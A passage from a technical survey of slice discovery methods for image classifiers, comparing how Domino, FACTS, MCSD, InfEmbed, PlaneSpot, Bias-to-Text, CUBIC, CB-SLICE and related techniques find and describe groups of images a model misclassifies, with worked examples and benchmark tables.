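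The result on real X-rays was harder to interpret. In ChestX-ray14, the team examined images without an effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Technicians had taken 38% of these from front to back, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand. Such images made up 55% of the network's errors and 60% of the flagged images. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network may use the patient's position as a cue. But front-to-back images are usually less clear, which could cause errors even if the network ignores position.

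The method uses one direction per class, so it can capture only one main failure in each, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The method would therefore miss most of the slices in NICO++.

### Why the confusion matrix did well

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Domino's mixture model with four other ways of grouping images, using the same embeddings for all five. On slices of natural images that were rare in training or had noisy labels, the mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.639, about double that of the next-best method, GEORGE. d'Eon and colleagues dispute the Spotlight's poor results, which did not match their own experience, and suspect that the experiments used too low a learning rate.

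The result was different for correlation slices, where the failure comes from a spurious feature. For these slices, the best method split the images by confusion matrix cell, without using the embeddings.

The reason is that a correlation slice in these tests consists of all the bias-conflicting images, so a classifier that relied entirely on the spurious feature would misclassify exactly those images. Even when a classifier relies on the feature only partly, most of its errors can belong to the slice. Suppose a test set has 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 of them with drains, and a classifier misses 5% of those with drains and half of those without. It misses 40 with drains and 100 without, so 71% of the images in the false-negative cell belong to the slice. Ten images drawn from that cell at random would give a precision-at-10 of about 0.7.

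Now suppose the failing kind makes up only 2% of the 1,000 images, with the same two miss rates. The classifier misses 10 of the 20 rare images and 49 of the others, so only 17% of the missed images belong to the slice. A method then has to use the embeddings to find the rare images among the other errors.

Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. This is a low-effort first step for a developer who suspects a spurious feature. But if two spurious features lead to the same wrong answer, a cell of the matrix does not separate the errors caused by each.

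Yenamandra and colleagues developed FACTS specifically for correlation slices. They found that Domino failed on these slices when the correlation was severe. They train a second network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes it towards a simple rule based on the spurious feature. They choose the penalty that makes the network's probability for the correct class vary most within each class. Ideally, this probability is near 1 for bias-aligned images and near 0 for bias-conflicting ones. FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using this network's predictions and CLIP embeddings. Its precision-at-10 was up to 35 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

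FACTS finds the errors of a deliberately biased network, and the original classifier may rely much less on the feature that causes them. A developer would have to measure the original classifier's accuracy on each slice before concluding that it has the same bias.

### Grouping methods since 2025

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, return to the search for a single group with high loss, but without requiring it to be a sphere. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours by CLIP embedding. It then gives every image a weight *w* between 0 and 1 to maximise

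Σ_i *w*_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j *w*_i *w*_j *q*_ij

Here *q*_ij is 1 if image *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the group. At λ = 0 the result is the list of highest-loss images. Increasing λ favours images that are each other's neighbours. The group can be curved or elongated as long as its members are linked.

The team tested MCSD on 886 public test cases from Domino's developers. One of the methods in the comparison was PlaneSpot, an earlier clustering method. The precision-at-10 figures were:

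| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

MCSD did best throughout, but it wasn't compared with the confusion matrix, so we don't know whether it is better than that simple split on correlation slices. The order of the methods can also change with the test. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) used synthetic images, and PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted failures, more than Domino or the Spotlight. The networks in that test were almost always wrong on the failing images and 99% accurate on the rest, a much larger gap than a real classifier is likely to show.

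*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) groups only the misclassified images. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A mixture model partly inspired by Domino groups errors that involve the same mistaken concepts. On one such model trained on Waterbirds, CB-SLICE reached a precision-at-10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino. But the labelled concepts included the background, which was the cue that the method was supposed to discover.

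Their results for an ordinary Waterbirds network are more informative about the older methods. Domino scored 0.53, GEORGE 0.34 and the Spotlight 0.05, which fits the warning from d'Eon and colleagues about spurious correlations. Konforti and colleagues also measured how much of each entire proposed slice belonged to the true slice it matched. For Domino the average was 5%, so anyone who looked beyond the first ten images would have seen mostly irrelevant ones.

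Grouping only errors can be misleading, because most misclassified dogs may be on grass simply because most dogs in the dataset are. *VISLIX* (2025), which examines object detectors, also clusters only the errors and leaves out isolated ones, but it then adds nearby correct detections to each group. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a failure as requiring a much higher error rate, within a class, for images with an attribute than for those without it.

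All the methods that group by embedding also enforce coherence within a slice only loosely, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out. A developer may not be able to tell which concept defines a slice, or what new images to collect. *HiBug2* (2025) instead generates visual attributes for the task first and then searches their combinations for high error rates, so each slice comes with a description. But on the ordinary Waterbirds network that Konforti and colleagues tested, it had a precision-at-10 of 0.25, less than half of Domino's.

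## Choosing the embedding

A method that groups images by their embeddings can separate them only by differences that the embeddings capture. For example, the team behind *Beyond Benchmarks* altered each of 887 test photographs of dogs in one of five ways, at one of four strengths, and the accuracy of a breed classifier fell from 90% to 38%. Clustering the embeddings of the altered images gave only three groups. One combined artificial snow with artificial rain, another combined motion blur with partly blacked-out images, and the third contained images covered by black bars. The clustering also put weak and strong versions of the same alteration together, so it would not have isolated the errors of a classifier that failed only in heavy rain.

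### The classifier's own embedding or an outside one

UDIS, GEORGE and the Spotlight all use the embedding from the classifier under test. This embedding contains every cue that can affect the prediction, but the network is trained only to tell the classes apart, so it may drop other distinctions. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* points out, for example, that GEORGE needed an outside embedding to find the blond men in CelebA well.

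An outside model such as CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings capture many of the things people tend to name. It also works when a developer can see a classifier's predictions but not its internal layers. However, CLIP gives a photograph the same embedding whichever classifier is under test, so two classifiers with opposite biases would differ only in their predictions. *AIA²* (2026), which looks for failing groups in text data, describes the same trade-off. Clustering by content ignores what the model does, while clustering by predictions mixes unrelated inputs. The paper's method combines content and predictions, as Domino does for images.

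Konforti and colleagues object that an outside model can only approximate the source of an error and may add biases of its own. Eyuboglu and colleagues also worry about added bias, because embeddings learned from web images and captions may make some groups of people harder to discover. Konforti and colleagues avoid outside models by using the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have. They set each concept to present or absent, measure how much the class probabilities change, and group the errors using only the concepts that matter most.

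### Domino's comparison

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the effect of the embedding by changing it while keeping Domino's mixture model fixed. For photographs, they compared CLIP, the classifier's own activations, an untrained network, and BiT, a large network trained without captions.

The first test used simulated classifiers, whose predictions came from a random process that made more errors on a chosen slice. Simulation was used because real classifiers may also fail on other slices, and a method gets no credit for finding those. CLIP reached a precision-at-10 of 0.570, nine percentage points above BiT and 23 above the untrained network. A simulated classifier has no layers, so this test could not include the classifier's own embedding.

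With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. BiT did as well as CLIP without training on captions, so captions can't explain the advantage over the classifier's activations. That advantage was much smaller on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues reason that if a classifier relies on a spurious feature, its activations are likely to encode it. Results on chest X-rays were similar: the classifier's activations did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices. Someone looking for a spurious feature therefore gains less from an outside embedding than the overall figures suggest.

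An outside embedding such as CLIP can work less well than the classifier's own activations. The PlaneSpot team ran Domino on drawings of simple shapes, first with CLIP and then with the classifier's activations. With the activations, the share of planted failures that Domino found rose from 64% to 80%, and the share of false discoveries fell from 7% to 2%. The team suspects that CLIP suits photographs better than drawings because photographs resemble the web images it was trained on.

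### Strengthening the bias before grouping

The classifier's own embedding may record a spurious feature alongside much else, which is why FACTS relies on a second, deliberately biased network. Yenamandra and colleagues train several versions of it, each of which minimises

average loss + λ‖*W*‖

Here ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the network's weights, and λ sets the penalty on them, known as weight decay. A large λ restricts the network too much for it to memorise exceptions. The team samples all classes equally during training, because a heavily restricted network might otherwise predict the most common class every time.

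They take each version at its highest training accuracy, compute the variance of the correct-class probabilities within each class, and keep the version with the highest average variance. Suppose a class has 90 bias-aligned images and 10 bias-conflicting ones. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the bias-aligned images and 0.1 on the bias-conflicting ones, the variance is 0.0576. If it gives 0.9 on all 100, the variance is zero.

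In the NICO++ version with a 95% correlation, this network was 23 percentage points more accurate on bias-aligned training images than on bias-conflicting ones. The difference was only 0.1 points for a standard network, because it had fitted nearly all the images in both groups.

The mixture model for each class then maximises, over the held-out images,

Σ_i log Σ_j P(*S*_j) × P(*z*_i | *S*_j) × P(*b*_i | *S*_j)^α

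Here *z*_i is the CLIP embedding, *b*_i is the list of raw class scores from the biased network, and the exponent α sets the weight of those scores. Domino's formula also includes the class label, which FACTS doesn't need because it handles each class separately. Finally, FACTS ranks the slices by accuracy and shows the top images from the least accurate ones.

On this version of NICO++, FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.27 for Domino and 0.19 for Jain and colleagues' single-direction method. FACTS and Domino both scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. Konforti and colleagues reported a much lower score for Domino on Waterbirds, so scores from different teams are hard to compare.

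Yenamandra and colleagues also tried giving the mixture model less information:

| Input to the mixture model | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 0.26 |
| CLIP only | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted class | 0.38 |
| Class scores only | 0.58 |
| CLIP and class scores | 0.62 |

The class scores contributed most to the result, and the design of NICO++ probably helped. Each context is paired with a different class, so the biased network's scores nearly identify the context. For example, a mammal on grass should get a high score for "bird", the class that usually appears on grass. If two spurious features were associated with the same class, the scores would be less useful for separating them, and the result would depend more on CLIP. FACTS also assumes that no image contains more than one spurious feature.

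### Grouping errors with the same cause

The methods so far treat a slice as coherent if its images look alike or share a concept. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo et al., 2023) instead requires that the model get the images in a slice "wrong for the same reason", and looks for that reason in the training data. Its method, InfEmbed, groups test images if the same training images influenced the model's predictions on them in similar ways.

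The influence of a training image *t* on a test image *x* is the change in the loss on *x* if someone removed *t* and retrained the network. Retraining for every image would take far too long, so InfEmbed estimates the change as

influence(*t*, *x*) = *g*_t · *H*⁻¹ *g*_x

Here *g*_t and *g*_x are the gradients of the loss on images *t* and *x* with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to those weights. Removing *t* would increase the loss on *x* if the influence is positive and decrease it if the influence is negative.

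A list of the influences of all the training images on *x* serves as the explanation for its prediction, and two errors have the same cause if their lists are similar. But a list from 100,000 training images has 100,000 entries. InfEmbed therefore approximates *H*⁻¹ by a product of smaller matrices, *M* Λ⁻¹ *M*ᵀ, and computes a shorter influence embedding:

μ(*x*) = Λ^(−1/2) *M*ᵀ *g*_x

Wang and colleagues normally used embeddings of 100 numbers per image. The dot product of a training image's embedding and a test image's embedding estimates how much the training image influenced the model's prediction on the test image. Test images with nearby embeddings therefore have similar lists of training-image influences. InfEmbed groups the test images with k-means. A variant keeps splitting the groups until it finds some that are larger than a chosen size and have accuracy below a chosen level.

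A simplified case shows why this tends to put the same type of error together. If the calculation uses only the final layer's weights and leaves out *H*, the similarity of two images is

(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*z* · *z*′)

Here *y* has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, *p* contains the predicted probabilities, and *z* is the ordinary embedding. Suppose the network gives two waterbirds probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 for "waterbird". The first factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If the second waterbird had a probability of 0.9, the factor would be 0.18. If the second image were a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird, the factor would be negative. The gradients determine the balance between errors and content, so this embedding doesn't need an exponent like Domino's γ.

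On trained classifiers from Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons across photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. On photographs, its precision-at-10 was 0.65 for rare slices (vs. 0.40 for Domino), 0.67 for noisy-label slices (vs. 0.60) and 0.55 for correlation slices (vs. 0.45). On X-ray correlation slices, the scores were nearly equal (0.62 vs. 0.60). On the synthetic shapes, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted failures and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's proposals were false, about twice PlaneSpot's share.

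InfEmbed can also show which training images most harmed a network's predictions on a slice. In one ImageNet slice, a network misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which can look like a thin snake. CLIP would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks. But a person who saw only the test images might have dismissed the slice as incoherent.

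Wang and colleagues tested this feature on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group and left the test images unchanged. In each case, the worst slice contained mid-puberty images, and about 80% of the training images that harmed it most contained the added cue. A table of accuracy by class could also have revealed the failing group, but not the harmful training images. Training images normally help the network classify test images of the same class, so the harm suggests that something else about these images misled it, though a person still has to work out what. InfEmbed also needs the network's weights and training data, neither of which Domino needs.

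### Clustering on a plane

PlaneSpot keeps the classifier's own embedding but reduces it to two dimensions, on the view that clusters are easier to find there. It handles one class at a time:

1. It collects the penultimate-layer embedding of each image and the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
2. It reduces each embedding to a point on a plane with scvis, a method first used to identify cell types, which tries to keep similar items close together.
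3. It rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the confidence, multiplied by a chosen weight, as a third coordinate.
4. It fits a mixture of normal distributions and picks the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

A cluster with 20 errors in 40 images scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and ranks above one with 8 errors in 10 images, which scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The ranking therefore favours clusters with many errors over smaller clusters with higher error rates.

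In tuning runs on synthetic shapes, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted failures without the confidence coordinate and 95% when the coordinate had a small weight. On COCO photographs with planted failures, PlaneSpot found 48%, compared with 38% for Domino and 14% for the Spotlight. Replacing scvis with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, lowered PlaneSpot's figure to 33%.

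PlaneSpot often merged several failures into one cluster. The team looked at the two-dimensional maps for ten of the worst cases and could easily see the separate failures in eight. In those eight, the embedding had separated the failures but the clustering step had merged them, so a person looking at the map might be better than the algorithm at telling failures apart.

PlaneSpot came last in the 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, who gave it and the other competing methods CLIP embeddings. PlaneSpot and the Spotlight were designed for the classifier's own embedding, so the comparison may understate how well both perform.

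### Newer embeddings

Yu and colleagues also varied the embedding for their own method, MCSD. They used two versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet labels to search for failures among blond people in CelebA. The classifier was 76.4% accurate on this class. On the slices MCSD found, its accuracy was 33.8% and 29.3% with the two CLIP versions and 32.8% with the ResNet-50, so the choice of embedding made little difference here.

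The choice of embedding may matter more for cues without an obvious name. The DINO models learn from images without captions or class labels. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) looked for pairs of images that were very similar in either CLIP's or DINO's embedding but not in the other's. CLIP matched images with the same type of object or the same printed text, even when their styles differed, while DINO matched images that looked alike. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found clusters that DINOv2 separated and CLIP did not. An unusual texture or a camera artefact might therefore form a group in a DINO embedding but not in a CLIP embedding.

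The choice of embedding can also change how image generators rank. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compared generators using embedding distances. OpenAI's ranked first and Qwen's second with CLIP, but they switched places with DINOv3. None of these three comparisons measured slice discovery, so they suggest what each embedding might reveal but don't show which finds more biases.

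A developer must also decide which part of the image to embed. *VISLIX* computes one embedding for a detected object and another for a larger window around it, then joins them. The surroundings can then affect the grouping even when the object would dominate a single embedding.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, which subtracts class averages for the same purpose, used PE-Core, a newer CLIP-type model. On the unaltered dog photographs, the subtraction largely removed the grouping by breed. The silhouette score for breeds fell from 0.64 to −0.13, and the new clusters included puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows. The classifier was 71% accurate on one cluster of 14 blurred or cluttered images, compared with 90% overall. But 53% of the images belonged to no cluster.

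The same procedure revealed little about 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos. The clusters mostly grouped the images by video, and the least accurate cluster (44%) consisted almost entirely of images from a low-quality video on which the classifier was already known to be 45% accurate. PE-Core was both the classifier and the embedding, so a mismatch between the two can't explain this. Subtracting the class average works best when each class appears in many settings, because the settings then cancel out in the average, but these vehicles appeared in only a few. The team suggests subtracting each video's average instead.

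## Describing discovered groups in words

A person looking at a row of failing images has to work out what they have in common. A phrase such as "forest background" is quicker to read, and a developer can test it by collecting more images that fit it.

### Domino's closest phrase

Because Domino uses CLIP embeddings, it can compare a slice directly with phrases. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this in four steps:

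1. They embed a long list of candidate phrases.
2. They average the embeddings of the images in the slice, weighting each image by how strongly it belongs.
3. They subtract the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
4. They take the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding and return the phrase with the highest value.

If *s* is the slice average, *c* the class average and *t* the embedding of a phrase, the score is

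score(*t*) = *t* · (*s* − *c*)

Without the subtraction, the class name would often score highest. For example, suppose embeddings had only two entries, one for how much an image looks like a waterbird and one for how much forest it shows. The slice average is (0.8, 0.6), the class average is (0.8, 0.1), and the phrases "waterbird" and "forest" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Compared with the slice average alone, "waterbird" scores 0.8 and "forest" scores 0.6. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.5), so "waterbird" scores 0 and "forest" scores 0.5.

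The candidate phrases can come from outside the dataset. For ImageNet, the team put "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates with gaps, had a language model fill them in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 most plausible results. For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 physicians' reports. The description of an X-ray slice is therefore a whole report, and the reader has to find the part that applies to the slice.

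On natural photographs, Domino ranked the true name of the slice, or a synonym, as follows:

| Slice type | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The first phrase is usually not the group's true name, and the true name is among the first ten only about half the time. This is still much better than guessing at random among thousands of phrases, which would almost never be right. The test may be a little harsh, since it counts a closely related word as a failure unless it is a listed synonym.

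### Captioning the errors

Bias-to-Text needs no list of phrases. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the images of one class that a network misclassified and run a captioning model on them. A keyword extractor then picks up to 20 words or short phrases that stand out in the captions. Many of these, such as "bird", simply describe the class, so the team scores each keyword *a* with CLIP:

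score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong images) − sim(*a*, correct images)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images. Suppose a network misclassified two waterbirds, whose similarities to "forest" are 0.24 and 0.26, and correctly classified two others, whose similarities are 0.21 and 0.23. The score for "forest" is 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03. If "bird" averages 0.28 for the misclassified pair and 0.29 for the correct pair, its score is −0.01, even though it fits both pairs better than "forest" does. The published scores go up to 7.01. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the team probably multiplied the scores by 100.

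These are some of the keywords for four classes:

| Class (accuracy) | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (86.0%) | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |
| Landbird (89.9%) | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| | bird | −1.64 | 93.8% |
| Ant (30.0%) | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% |
| Stethoscope (69.1%) | baby | 1.23 | 24.4% |
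| | stethoscope | −3.04 | 93.3% |

A high-scoring keyword describes the images that the network gets wrong, which are usually the bias-conflicting ones. The network that misclassifies blond men has learned to associate blond hair with women, so the keyword "man" is the opposite of the cue it relies on.

The scores give only a rough order. "Player" has a lower score than "man" even though its accuracy is also lower. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and accuracy for the waterbird class, but in that comparison they measured accuracy by how well CLIP similarity to the keyword separates correct from misclassified images. The score measures almost the same thing, so a strong correlation is expected. The accuracy in the last column is a better guide to how serious a failure is.

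A keyword can also be useful without being literally true. The team ran a network trained on ImageNet on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. The top keyword for wardrobes was "cave". The captioning model had described one wardrobe, in a Tanzanian home with an income of $32 a month, as a cave full of surprises. The team noticed that wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark places. In ImageNet, the keyword "bee" appeared for images labelled "fly" because the pictures showed bees and the labels were wrong. A developer therefore has to look at the images behind a keyword before treating it as a bias.

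The choice of captioning model mattered little for the main biases. All five models the team tried produced "man" for blond people, "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds, but only one produced "rainforest" or "lake".

Once a bias has a name, a program can use the name to supply the missing group labels. Kim and colleagues had CLIP sort the training images into groups using the keywords, then retrained the network to reduce its loss on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on the CelebA hair-colour task was 90.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 90.0% for the same method with the true group labels. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the biases it detects to edit images, creating new bias-conflicting examples for training.

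### Masking images first

CLIP and captioning models process the whole image, including parts that had no effect on the classifier. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) use Grad-CAM heatmaps from the classifier to hide those parts. They reason that a biased classifier's heatmaps tend to highlight the spurious feature, so masking the rest of the image should make that feature easier to group or name. They apply the mask before CLIP embeds the image in Domino and FACTS, and before the captioning model describes it in Bias-to-Text.

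The paper gives the masked version of an image *x* as

*h*(*x*) = 1{*x* ⊙ GradCAM(*x*) ≥ τ}

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel value by the heatmap value at the same place, which lies between 0 and 1. The expression 1{…} equals 1 where the product reaches the threshold τ and 0 elsewhere. Read literally, this formula produces a binary image. With τ = 0.5 and a heatmap value of 0.9, a pixel with brightness 0.8 becomes 1 and a pixel with brightness 0.3 becomes 0, so dark objects would disappear even where the heatmap was strongest.

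The team more likely kept the original pixels wherever the heatmap itself reached the threshold. They threshold the heatmap alone in another experiment in the paper, and a captioning model would have trouble with a binary image. The two versions would give different embeddings and captions, so anyone repeating the work should check which one the team's public code uses.

The table gives each method's precision-at-10, in per cent, first without and then with masking:

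| Dataset | Domino | Bias-to-Text | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 97.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| CelebA | 87.0 → 90.0 | 64.0 → 70.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 24.0 → 25.0 | not tested | 55.0 → 60.0 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 24.0 → 24.0 | not tested | 60.8 → 66.7 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 24.0 → 25.4 | not tested | 61.0 → 65.0 |

FACTS gained four to six points on NICO++, while Domino barely changed, possibly because the heatmaps for FACTS come from its deliberately biased network, which should focus more on the spurious feature than the ordinary classifier that Domino examines does. The comparison includes no measure of spread over repeated runs, so Domino's small gains may be chance. Marani and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for each dataset. A developer without group labels could not use precision-at-10 to choose it, though the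 team suggests starting at 0.5.

Precision-at-10 measures only whether a method found the right images, so the team tested the keywords by adding them to the phrases that CLIP uses to classify images. On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 55.0% with the original Bias-to-Text keywords and 63.1% with those from masked images. The paper describes an improvement on every dataset, but in its results accuracy fell from 77.1% to 74.6% on the 95% version of NICO++.

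### Finding biases without known errors

Bias-to-Text can caption only misclassified images that are in the test set. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, there are no misclassified waterbirds on land to caption. Two methods from 2025 avoid this problem by starting from words instead of misclassified images.

The first, Classifier-to-Bias, needs no labelled images at all. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, give a language model a description of the task and the names of the classes. For each class, the language model proposes attributes that might matter, such as the shape of a birdhouse, and possible values, such as rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. It then writes a caption for each combination, and a search engine or CLIP retrieves 20 matching images. The captions serve as labels, so the team can run the classifier on the images and compute, for each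 value *b*,

score(*b*) = accuracy for *b* − average accuracy for the attribute's other values

If a classifier recognises 95% of the rectangular birdhouses, 85% of the cylindrical ones and 60% of the spherical ones, the score for "spherical" is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. In the team's experiments, one ImageNet classifier did better on rectangular birdhouses and worse on spherical ones.

Guimard and colleagues checked the method by comparing its proposals with biases measured from existing attribute labels. On CelebA, it found 10.8% to 12.3% of these biases with the right direction, compared with 4.5% for Bias-to-Text. It found another 6.9% to 7.8% with the wrong direction, reporting better accuracy where the classifier did worse, or the reverse. On an ImageNet test set with 16 labelled factors, the right direction (7.5% to 11.2%) was about as common as the wrong one (7.2% to 12.0%). The program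 that matched the proposed names with the labelled ones may have missed some correct answers, but that does not explain the wrong directions.

The small number of images probably contributed, because the team counted a difference of five percentage points as a bias, and a single image out of 20 changes the accuracy by that much. Retrieval also makes mistakes. For example, CLIP had trouble finding CelebA portraits that combined two requested attributes. The method is best used to suggest biases, which a developer can then test on more images with checked labels.

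*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) also starts from words but does not require collecting images for the search. It works for yes-or-no classifiers made of one linear layer on top of frozen CLIP embeddings. These classifiers separate the two classes with a flat boundary. Since CLIP places text in the same space as images, the classifier can process a phrase as if it were an image.

CUBIC starts with a word that fits every image in the dataset, such as "person", and measures which way its embedding moves when a concept is added:

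score(*C*) = *n* · (*f*(*L*, *C*) − *f*(*L*)) / ‖*f*(*L*, *C*) − *f*(*L*)‖

Here *f*(*L*) is the embedding of the general word, *f*(*L*, *C*) is the embedding of the word together with the concept, and *n* is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards class 1. For example, suppose "person" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and "person, blond" has (0.8, 0.9). Adding "blond" moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. If *n* is (1, 0), the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so "blond" pushes the classifier towards class 1.

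The team computes this score for about 160,000 concepts taken from captions of web images. The highest-scoring concepts include core features. For example, "sunglasses" should score highly for a classifier that detects eyeglasses. A language model therefore removes concepts related to the class. If it wrongly treats a spurious feature as related, the results omit that bias.

Méndez and colleagues trained classifiers on more than 4,000 selections from CelebA, each with a planted correlation. CUBIC's top concept was correct in 21.3% of cases, and at least one of its top five was correct in 37.3%. Bias-to-Text scored 4.4% and 14.5%, but some selections contained no bias-conflicting images, so in those cases it had no relevant errors to caption. On Waterbirds the two methods were close. Bias-to-Text did better when only the top result was counted (33.3% vs. 29.2%), while CUBIC did better when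 the top five were counted (70.8% vs. 62.5%).

CUBIC's scores are better for comparing classifiers than for judging a single one. Across versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, ranking the classifiers by their score for a water background gave almost the same order as ranking them by measured bias. But a classifier with a score near zero could still be biased. One classifier had a score of −0.002 and a measured bias of −11.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, while another had a score of 0.045 and a bias of only 2.1.

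### Keywords from the classifier's own concepts

Konforti and colleagues also describe groups without using a second model. Their method, CB-SLICE, takes its keywords from the predicted concepts it uses to group the errors. For each slice, it sets one concept at a time to present or absent and measures how much this changes the probability that an image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the keywords, and the concept labels show whether the model predicted each one correctly.

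This extra information separates two kinds of failure. In one Waterbirds slice, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of images labeled "medium size" show waterbirds, so the mistake made "waterbird" a likely answer. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, which suggests that the background alone did not cause the errors. In a CelebA slice of blond men, the model predicted all the keyword concepts correctly but still got the person's sex wrong. It was trained on few examples of blond men without a big nose.

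For a slice of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man", neither of which explains the errors. However, Konforti and colleagues compared the descriptions only on selected examples and did not count how often each method was right. CB-SLICE also requires much more labelling. For Waterbirds, the team used 112 labels for the birds' parts and appearance, plus labels for the background. For another dataset, they generated the concept labels automatically.

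The methods differ most in what a developer has to supply:

| Method | Labelled images for the search | Source of the words | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | class labels | list of candidate phrases | shared image-text embedding |
| Bias-to-Text | class labels, with some relevant errors | captions | captioning model and CLIP |
| Classifier-to-Bias | none | language model | task description, class names and image search |
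| CUBIC | none after training | 160,000 general concepts | linear classifier on CLIP and a word that fits every image |
| CB-SLICE | class and concept labels, with some relevant errors | labelled concepts | concept bottleneck model |

### Biases without a name

All of these methods can miss a bias that has no ready name. Domino's ImageNet list contains single words, so it could return "forest" but not "bamboo forest". Captioning models tend to mention what people mention in captions, so they would probably leave out the artefact above people's heads that UDIS found in CelebA. Kim and colleagues tried Bias-to-Text on chest X-rays and got captions that included "broken nose". They concluded that the method would need a captioning model trained for such images. Méndez and colleagues similarly warn that CUBIC is unlikely to find concepts that CLIP does not represent well.

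Masking does not help if the cue has no particular location. Marani and colleagues note that ViG-Bias will not detect differences in noise or overall brightness between cameras or scanners, because these affect the whole image.

Domino returns a phrase even for a slice whose images have nothing in common, because one phrase always scores highest. A fluent description is therefore not evidence that the slice is coherent. Bias-to-Text has a partial safeguard, because a keyword that fits the correctly classified images as well as the misclassified ones scores near zero.

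Captions also rarely mention objects that are missing from an image. In the drain study, the classifier misclassified X-rays because they showed no drain. The word "drain" would fit the correctly classified X-rays better, so Bias-to-Text would give it a negative score, as it did with "actress" for blond people. But the method takes its keywords only from captions of misclassified images, where "drain" might never appear. A developer could also caption the correctly classified images and look for the keywords with the most negative scores.

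## Ranking image regions

Suppose a classifier often misses butterflies when there are no flowers in the picture. A slice discovery method might return misclassified butterflies on leaves, on bare ground and in flight, but none of these images contains a flower, the cue the classifier relies on. Another slice might show misclassified bees on flowers, but the cause could be the flowers, the leaves around them or the way the bees are facing. Region methods narrow down the cause by comparing parts of images. If the flowers from many images form their own cluster, a program can measure how accuracy changes when a flower is present.

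### From regions to a ranked list

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, developed such a method for models like CLIP that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller collection of images and captions. These models classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each class name and choosing the closest. RaVL needs images with class labels, but no labels for flowers or any other cue. It has five steps:

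1. It cuts each image into regions, either four equal quarters or boxes that a separate network proposes.
2. It embeds each region with the model under test and compares it with every class name, as if it were a whole image.
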